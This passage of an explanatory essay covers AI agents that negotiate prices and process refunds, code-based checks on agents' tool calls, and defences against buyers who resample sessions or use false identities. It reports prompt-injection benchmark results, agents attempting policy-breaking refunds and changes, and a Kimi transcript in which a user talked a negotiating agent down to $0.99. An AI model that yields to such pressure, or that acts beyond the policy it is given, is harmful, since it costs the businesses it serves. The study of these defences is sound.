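The target can change during a negotiation, for instance when fuel prices move, and a simple formula might then produce an offer lower than the last one. Suppose the lowest rate is $1,800, the target is $2,100 and β is 1. In round 5 the broker offers $1,950. If the target then drops to $2,000, the formula gives only $1,920 in round 6, which a carrier would take as bad faith. The study's rule instead moves to the first step on the new curve that is at least as high as the last offer, which here is step 8 at $1,960, and continues from there. If the last offer is above the new target, the rule repeats that offer.

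The study compared this rule with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model that chose its own offers. The model averaged 2.64 retractions per negotiation over 2,250 negotiations, while the rule made none over 225. The researchers deliberately did not tell the model to avoid retractions, so a better prompt might have prevented many of them. In a larger test with the same kind of price changes, simple formulas with a fixed β made at most 0.26 retractions per negotiation, so the price changes probably explain only a small part of the model's retractions.

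The share of negotiations that ended in a deal depended heavily on the carrier, which was a scripted program.

| Carrier | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: concedes steadily | 100% | 97.6% |
| Deadline exploiter: barely moves until after round 7 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Tit-for-tat: copies the broker's concessions | 93.3% | about 60% |
| Anchoring: starts very high, then concedes slowly | 24.4% | 60.9% |
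| Hardliner: hardly moves and may leave after round 8 | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| All carriers | 64.4% | 69.6% |

(The model's tit-for-tat figure follows from its overall average.)

The overall difference is not statistically significant, but the model did much better with the two toughest carriers. The amount each broker could pay may explain this better than bargaining skill does. The hardliner leaves unless the broker's offer has risen 60% of the way from the lowest rate to the highest by round 8. The rule never offers more than its target, which started at the middle of that range, so it could rarely satisfy the hardliner. The model could go up to the highest rate, and it was instructed that losing a load costs more than paying slightly too much. A rule with a higher limit would probably have closed more of these deals too.

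The rule kept 69% of the range for the broker on the deals it closed, compared with 64.2% for the model on its own deals. But the model's deals included more of the difficult carriers. If failed negotiations count as zero, the rule averaged 44.4% of the range and the model 44.7%, so neither was clearly better for the broker.

In another experiment, language models played the carriers and the rule again played the broker. The rule reached a deal with 52.9% of the hardliners, compared with 4.4% when a program played them. The prompts didn't reproduce the scripted carriers exactly, but the result suggests that a model told to be tough may still concede more often than a program.

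The study didn't let a carrier negotiate repeatedly over the same load. A carrier that did so with an unchanged target would see the same offers each time and learn that it could get the target rate by waiting until the tenth round.

### Checking the agent's actions

Refunds and cancellations are harder to reduce to one number because they depend on conditions such as when the customer booked. Two systems from 2026 let the language model run the conversation and choose its tool calls, the commands that change a booking or issue a refund, but check each call before it takes effect. Xu and Zhu propose a similar arrangement for buyers, in which code sets the most an agent may pay and checks each action before sending it.

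*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model once to turn a company's written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applies to each tool call within microseconds. The code takes facts only from the company's systems and the customer's own messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has confirmed a change doesn't count.

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on simulated customer-service desks run by a small open model. With the rules in place, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. Most of the blocked changes lacked the customer's confirmation. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 fell under two policy clauses for which the system had produced no rule.

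The agents still completed about as many tasks as before. On a single attempt, the airline agent's success rate went from 39.2% to 47.6% and the retail agent's from 52.4% to 50.2%, and neither change was statistically significant. But some rules blocked legitimate requests. Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified but cabin upgrades are allowed, and the rule meant to enforce this blocked upgrades too.

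The first drafts of the rules had worse faults. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, and one draft rule enforcing this also blocked the lookup that identifies the customer. The system has automatic safeguards that catch such faults. When Yu and colleagues switched them all off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system with stronger models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The system blocked 93 tool calls in 68 of 600 airline conversations, and 153 in 131 of 1,368 retail conversations. The blocked calls included 42 cancellations of ineligible bookings, 22 attempts to add bags the customer hadn't requested and 24 refunds to the wrong place. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%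 in the airline conversations and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail ones. The agent receives an explanation for each blocked call, and it completed the task in about 80% of the conversations that had one.

Both systems reduce task completion much more in general office work. On a prompt-injection benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues' rules reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, the drop in ordinary tasks completed ranged from 5 percentage points for travel bookings to 76 for workplace chat. Their rules stop the agent from acting on a recipient or web address that the user didn't name, and in workplace chat the agent often has to find these in what it reads.

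A price floor should cost a shop far less than this. The code only has to check whether the agreed price is below $80, and it would refuse a legitimate sale only if the floor was wrong or out of date, or if an employee had approved an exception.

Rules that depend on what the customer says are easier to get around by resampling. Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules let an insured customer cancel because of illness or bad weather, and take the reason from the conversation. A customer who is refused after admitting to booking by accident could open a new session and claim to be ill. The code always treats the same claim the same way, but the customer can change the claim. Rules based on the shop's own records, such as the booking date, don't have this problem.

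### What a seller gives up by not varying prices

Some customers would pay more than others, but economic theory suggests that random variation or bargaining is usually a poor way for a seller to exploit this. *Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) considers a seller who can commit to a price and who meets buyers one at a time. If the buyers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, the seller does best to quote each one a single take-it-or-leave-it price. This holds for one object or many, for any number of buyers, and whether the seller already knows how much buyers tend to pay or learns it along the way. A seller can commit to a price by setting it in code, but not by leaving it to a language model that yields to persuasion.

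For prices that vary purely at random, the reason is simple. The seller's expected profit is an average of the profits it would make at each of the prices, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. Suppose the shop pays $70 for the item, and the most that customers would pay is spread evenly between $80 and $110. At a price of p in that range, the average profit per customer is

(p − 70) × (110 − p) / 30

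The best price is $90, which earns $13.33 per customer. Prices spread evenly between $85 and $95 earn $13.06 per customer if each customer negotiates once. If every customer runs 99 sessions and pays about $85.10 when they buy, profit falls to $12.53 per customer.

Bargaining is different because a customer's refusal can bring a lower price. Suppose half of the customers would pay up to $100 and the other half up to $86. The shop earns $16 per customer if it charges everyone $86, and $15 if it charges $100 and sells only to the first half. It would like to start at $100 and offer $86 only to those who refuse, but customers who would pay $100 then have a reason to refuse too.

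The shop could make the second offer only some of the time. Let q be the chance that a refusal brings an offer of $86. A customer who would pay $100 gains $14 × q on average by refusing, so the first price can be at most $100 − $14q. The average profit is then

½ × (30 − 14q) + ½ × 16q = 15 + q

This is highest when q is 1, meaning everyone pays $86. The shop gains nothing by keeping customers uncertain. *Possibly Final Offers* presents this as an example of Riley and Zeckhauser's result.

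The result can change if buyers dislike risk. *When to Haggle* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2001) shows that a seller may then gain by choosing at random whether to make a second offer. In the example, suppose a customer's satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount saved, so that a certain small saving can be worth more than a chance of a larger one. The shop then earns the most by asking $95.43 first and, if the customer refuses, offering $86 about 57% of the time. It earns $17.29 per customer, $1.29 more than at a fixed price of $86.

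That gain depends on customers being unable to try again. A customer who refuses $95.43 and gets no second offer can open another session, and will almost certainly be offered $86 within a few attempts. If every customer does this, the profit falls back to $16. Buyers' software may also have little reason to avoid risk over a saving of $14.

A shop that sells several different items can gain far more from randomness. It can sell lotteries, in which the customer pays a set price and receives an item chosen at random. In *Pricing Randomized Allocations*, Briest, Chawla and colleagues (2009) study customers who want only one item. If each customer may buy only one lottery and the shop has more than four kinds of item, the ratio of revenue from the best lotteries to revenue from the best fixed prices has no upper limit.

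Lotteries have only a limited advantage over fixed prices if customers can buy as many lotteries as they like, with a separate random draw for each. Briest and colleagues prove that lotteries can then earn more than fixed prices by at most a factor proportional to log n, where n is the number of kinds of item, and that the factor can be that large. *Buy-many mechanisms are not much better than item pricing* (Chawla, Teng and Tzamos, 2019) extends the upper limit to customers who may want several items and value combinations of them in any way. *Fine-Grained Buy-Many Mechanisms Are Not Much Better Than Bundling* (2022) considers customers who can buy at most k times and have to choose all their purchases in advance.

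A buyer who resamples has even more power than the customers in these theorems, who pay for every lottery, even when they dislike the outcome. Suppose a shop sells a red kettle for $100 and a kettle that is equally likely to be red or blue for $80. A customer who wants red would spend $160 on average buying random kettles until they got one, so the $100 kettle is the better deal. But if the customer can see the colour before paying and start again for free, they can get a red kettle for $80.

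A negotiating agent shows its price before the buyer pays, so a buyer with enough free sessions gets close to the lowest price the code ever offers. The shop then earns about what it would by charging everyone that price.

The shop can still charge different prices for different terms. It could offer the item at $85 with slow delivery and $92 with fast delivery, or sell two for $170. If the code always attaches the same price to the same terms, a buyer can't get fast delivery for $85 by opening a new session.

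## Limiting and linking a buyer's sessions

A shop that lets its language model set prices can still make resampling less rewarding by limiting how many sessions a buyer opens, charging for each session, or trying to link sessions that come from the same buyer. Most of these defences depend on knowing who the buyer is, but software can open accounts almost as easily as sessions.

### Limits and waiting periods

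If the shop allows three sessions per account for the same item, a buyer with one account has about a 3% chance of a breach in the worked example. To enforce the limit, the shop has to make customers log in before the agent names a price. A buyer can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

| Accounts | Sessions | Chance of a breach | Expected lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% | $86.68 |
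| 10 | 30 | 26% | $78.73 |
| 100 | 300 | 95% | $61.23 |

The limit does less to prevent ordinary bargain hunting. If no breach occurs, three sessions lower the expected best price from $90 to $87.50. That is half of what a buyer could save on ordinary prices with unlimited sessions.

Whether extra accounts are worth opening depends on what they cost. For a buyer who already has an $85 offer, an account that allows m sessions is worth

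25 × (1 − 0.99^m) dollars

This comes to 74 cents for three sessions and 25 cents for one. If every account needs a 30-cent phone number, searching for a breach is profitable with a limit of three sessions but not with a limit of one.

A cooling-off period spreads the sessions out. If each session has a 1% chance of a breach and each account gets one session a day, a buyer with one account needs 100 days on average to find a breach, but a buyer with 100 accounts has a 63% chance each day. The wait is also harder on someone who needs the item tonight than on a reseller, who can try other items in the meantime. The shop should therefore count an account's sessions across its whole catalogue, not just for each item.

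### Charging for attempts

A fee per session works even if the shop knows nothing about the buyer, because opening new accounts doesn't reduce the fee. In the worked example, another try for a breach is worth 25 cents to the buyer, so any higher fee makes trying again unprofitable. A slightly lower fee still protects the shop's income. At 20 cents, a buyer who waits for a breach pays an average of $20 in fees plus $60 for the item, which adds up to the shop's $80 floor.

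But the shop has to guess the right fee. A buyer who finds a script that doubles the breach rate will keep resampling unless the fee is at least 50 cents, and on expensive items the fee would have to be many times higher. Honest customers may also resent paying to ask for a price. The shop could deduct the fee from the price when a session ends in a sale. A customer who accepts the first offer then pays nothing extra, while a buyer who resamples loses the fee on every session it discards.

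A refundable deposit is much weaker. If the shop returns $10 at the end of each session, the buyer can use the same $10 for the next one. Running 50 sessions at once would tie up $500 for a few minutes, but running them in sequence would tie up only $10.

Fees deter buyers more effectively when another session is worth less to them. The same is true of false names in online voting. In a tied majority election, one extra vote under a false name raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a rule under which each vote of lead raises that chance by only one percentage point, so even a small cost per false name removes the incentive. In bargaining, a hard price floor also reduces the value of another try. For a buyer with an $86 offer, another session is worth 31 cents if the agent can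 breach its floor and 5 cents if it can't.

### Remembering earlier offers

A shop that recognizes a returning buyer can have its code repeat the last offer, as with repeatable quotes. This also suits an honest customer who comes back the next morning hoping yesterday's $87 offer still stands. Giving the language model the record of the earlier session and letting it bargain again is riskier. The buyer already knows that $87 is available and can bargain down from there, so the price may fall a little further with each visit.

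The shop could recognize buyers by their account, payment card, delivery address or browser. A buyer can change most of these, and many sessions end before the shop learns the card or address. If the shop recognizes the buyer in 90% of later sessions and repeats its first offer each time, the chance of a breach in 100 sessions falls from 63% to about 10%. But the chance rises to 64% if the buyer runs 1,000 sessions, which cost only $10 at a cent each.

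Memory should work much better for refunds, because a refund concerns an existing order. The shop can link every session about that order by its number, whichever account or device the customer uses. If a customer first admits to booking by accident and later claims to have been ill, the shop would have both statements on file.

### Spotting abandoned sessions

The shop can also look for items that attract many negotiations and few sales, without knowing who is behind them. If an item usually has 20 abandoned sessions a day, that number will typically vary by four or five by chance. A hundred sessions in an afternoon would be obvious, but a buyer that opened only two a day would be very hard to notice and would reach 100 in 50 days. The buyer could also make its sessions harder to detect by spreading them over many items or rewording its messages.

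This kind of detection doesn't identify the buyer, but the shop can still respond by refusing to negotiate over the item for a day and selling it at a fixed $90. Honest customers then can't haggle, and a prankster could cause this on purpose.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists statistical detection of groups of false identities as one of its controls. The detection uses the identities' behaviour and data such as connection details. The paper classes it as a way to recover from an attack, and treats a link between each agent and a responsible person as the foundation. No study found so far measures how well a shop can identify resampling among its abandoned sessions.

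### The Kimi promotion

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Kimi, has let customers bargain over a subscription in public. An agent named Kimmmmy could lower the price of the first month of a plan that normally costs $19 a month. Kimi's rules allow one discounted purchase per account, forbid the bulk registration of fake accounts, and make prices quoted in chat non-binding. They don't state any limit on the number of conversations.

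The rules even reward users whose friends try the bargaining, so the company presumably wanted more conversations. Existing subscribers, who can't use the discount themselves, may haggle and pass the link to someone who can. Each link works for one account and stays valid while the promotion runs. Several people could therefore bargain for the same purchase and keep the best link. A limit on the buyer's own conversations would miss most of those sessions.

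In a transcript shared on Kimi's site, the price started at $11.99. Kimmmmy explained that it had to rate the user after every message and that the score moved the price in steps. The user then mostly just kept telling it to raise the score. By the agent's account, the price fell to $8.99, $6.99, $4.99 and $3.49, rose once along the way, and reached $0.99 after about two dozen messages. The score later reached its maximum of 100, but the price stayed at $0.99.

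In Kimi's *Influencer AI Ambassador Pitch*, another user with a $0.99 offer asked for a free month in exchange for publicity, and the agent refused to go lower. This is consistent with a minimum price set in the company's code, although two transcripts aren't enough to prove it. People also tend to share their best results, so these conversations are weak evidence of the typical price.

Neither user needed to resample, because each reached the lowest price by persisting in one conversation. A shop that limits sessions would therefore also need to limit either the length of each session or the total discount.

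The limit on purchases matters more here because, at $0.99, each new account saves its owner $18.01 on the first month. Someone who opened a new account every month for a year would pay $11.88 instead of $228. That is a much stronger reason to create false accounts than the 74 cents in the worked example. There are no public figures on how many people did this, what the average customer paid or whether the promotion lost money.

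### False identities in theory

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur studied networks of computers that store each other's files or share work, and asked how one computer could verify that two others were separate. The paper proves that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can pose as several except under unrealistic conditions.

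Without such an authority, two participants can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one alone could not. A website might require a solved puzzle for each new account, with each puzzle taking an ordinary computer a minute. A buyer with 100 times the computing power can then open 100 accounts in that minute. Unless the site tests all accounts at the same time, even an ordinary computer can open any number of them by solving one puzzle after another. The refundable deposit fails for the same reason.

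Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If three existing accounts must vouch for each new one, a buyer who gets three false accounts accepted can use them to vouch for as many others as it likes.

Unlike the computers in Douceur's paper, a shop can rely on an authority, such as a bank, a phone company or a government, to identify buyers. Douceur warns that systems often rely on such an authority without their designers noticing, for example when they treat internet addresses as identities. A limit per phone number is only as strong as the phone company's control over new numbers.

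False names cause a related problem in auctions. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) considers an auction of several goods in which each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other bidders' total gain. In one example, a bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival would pay 12 for the pair but nothing for one alone. The first bidder wins both goods either way, but it pays 12 if it bids under one name and 10, or 5 per good, if it bids 7 for each good under a separate name.

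There is a proof that no auction of several goods can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most and also make false names useless. The problem arises when a shop wants different customers to pay different prices. It doesn't arise when a shop sells a single item at one fixed price, because a second name then gets a buyer nothing.

Conitzer and Yokoo describe a variant that looks more like resampling, because one of the false names never pays. A bidder wants only item B, which it values at $20. A rival bids $100 for A and B together, and another bids $40 for A. The first bidder offers $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another, and wins both. The auction charges $40 for A and nothing for B. The bidder collects B and ignores the emails about A, so it pays nothing.

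Checking everyone's identity would prevent this but is expensive. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes checking only some of the bidders. Wherever one person could profit by placing a set of bids under false names, the auctioneer asks at least two of those names for identification. One person can answer for only one of them, so the auctioneer drops the names that fail the check and recalculates the result.

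A limit on purchases, like Kimi's, needs only a check at checkout, but a shop that limits sessions would have to check identities before its agent names a price. By the time a buyer accepts $60, they have already used the other 99 sessions to find that price, and dropping those sessions doesn't change it.

### Identity schemes for shopping agents

Under the card companies' new schemes, a shop learns more about the agent than about the person behind it. Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, to help shops tell shopping agents from malicious bots. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent and gives it a unique signing key. The agent signs its requests with the key, and the shop checks the signature.

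The agent can also tell the shop whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the shop before, which helps with known customers. But the shop might not be able to distinguish a genuine new customer from a buyer's hundredth false account if both used the same approved agent.

Mastercard launched a payment option in September 2026 that gives an agent a virtual card with limits the cardholder can set. Its Verifiable Intent system records who authorized the agent and what it was allowed to buy (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Mastercard presents the system as a way to help with purchase disputes, so it may not give a shop any information about sessions that end without a purchase.

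These schemes are still developing, and Visa's own shopping product was only being deployed in September. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets standards for payment cards, is working on a way to share what a customer authorized an agent to do. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win, so a shop that accepted only one would turn away many honest agents.

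Proof of personhood comes closer to what a session limit needs. It shows, for instance through an iris scan, that an account belongs to a person with no other account in the system. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for agents themselves, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. AgentKit, a system from the identity project World, therefore links agents to people. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* describes how AgentKit combines World's proof of personhood with x402, a protocol that lets agents make small payments for access to online services.

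The search company Exa already uses AgentKit to count free trials. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that two agents of the same person share one allowance and can pay for each request after it runs out. A shop could likewise give each person three free negotiation sessions and charge 30 cents for each further one. DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* argues for combining per-person limits with payment, because payment alone lets agents with enough money take everything that is scarce.

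World also tested a limit on purchases. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that agents bought 500 discounted hats, limited to one per verified person, and that running extra agents didn't get anyone a second hat. This is encouraging, but few people would go to much trouble for an extra hat. If the discount were large, buyers might pay to borrow other people's verified identities. A limit per person also doesn't stop honest customers from comparing prices with each other, as the mattress shoppers did.

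*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, an open registry without such checks, where agents receive public ratings on several blockchains. On one of them, Base, the study flagged 92.6% of the ratings as coming from false identities. The rate was just as high among ratings with a proof of payment, because the system never checked those proofs.

*Anduin* (2026) tries to solve this by calculating reputations from actual payments, so that a false history costs money to build. It rates the services that agents buy, but a shop could rate its buyers similarly, allowing one session to a new account and more to customers with past purchases.

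### What honest customers lose

Conitzer and Yokoo note that people strongly dislike giving websites information that fully identifies them, and expect that requiring it would ruin most online services. A shop that asked for a passport before quoting a price for a $100 item would probably lose far more in sales than it saved by preventing breaches.

Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a site doesn't need to know who its visitors are if it can be sure each one is rate-limited. Anonymous credentials could provide this assurance by letting visitors prove they are within the limit without giving their names. Mozilla adds that the limit must be tied to something scarce, which again raises Douceur's problem of who issues the credentials and to whom.

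Limits per internet address need no personal details, but many people can share one address. If 200 people in an office share an address with a limit of three sessions, the fourth customer can't negotiate. Conitzer and Yokoo conclude that such limits have to be rather high, and a buyer with access to several addresses then gets many sessions. They add that even a few false names can bring a large benefit, as the first three sessions do in the worked example.

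Honest customers also come back. Someone might ask for a price at lunch, discuss it at home and return twice before buying. If a limit blocks the last visit, the shop loses the sale, so the limit should at least let the customer accept an earlier offer.

Many more customers will want their software to compare prices without buying. Sataua cites a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers in which 35% chose comparisons across retailers as one of the features they valued most, but only 7% would let an AI assistant buy under preset conditions without their approval. Many honest sessions will therefore end without a purchase, and a shop that treats every abandoned session as suspicious would penalize ordinary shoppers. A limit of three sessions per shop shouldn't get in their way, because comparing five shops takes only one or two sessions with each.

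Designers of buyers' software could also limit its sessions voluntarily. Xu and Zhu advise them to apply sellers' contact limits and cooling-off periods before calculating how many negotiations to open, and to count the seller's attention among the resources each negotiation uses. A buyer trying to find a breach has no reason to follow this advice, but a company whose agent serves many customers may do so to keep shops from blocking it.

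A buyer that counts the seller's costs as well as its own would still need contact limits. If a session costs the buyer one cent and the seller five, the buyer would treat it as costing six cents, which is still well below the 25 cents at which searching for a breach stops being worthwhile.
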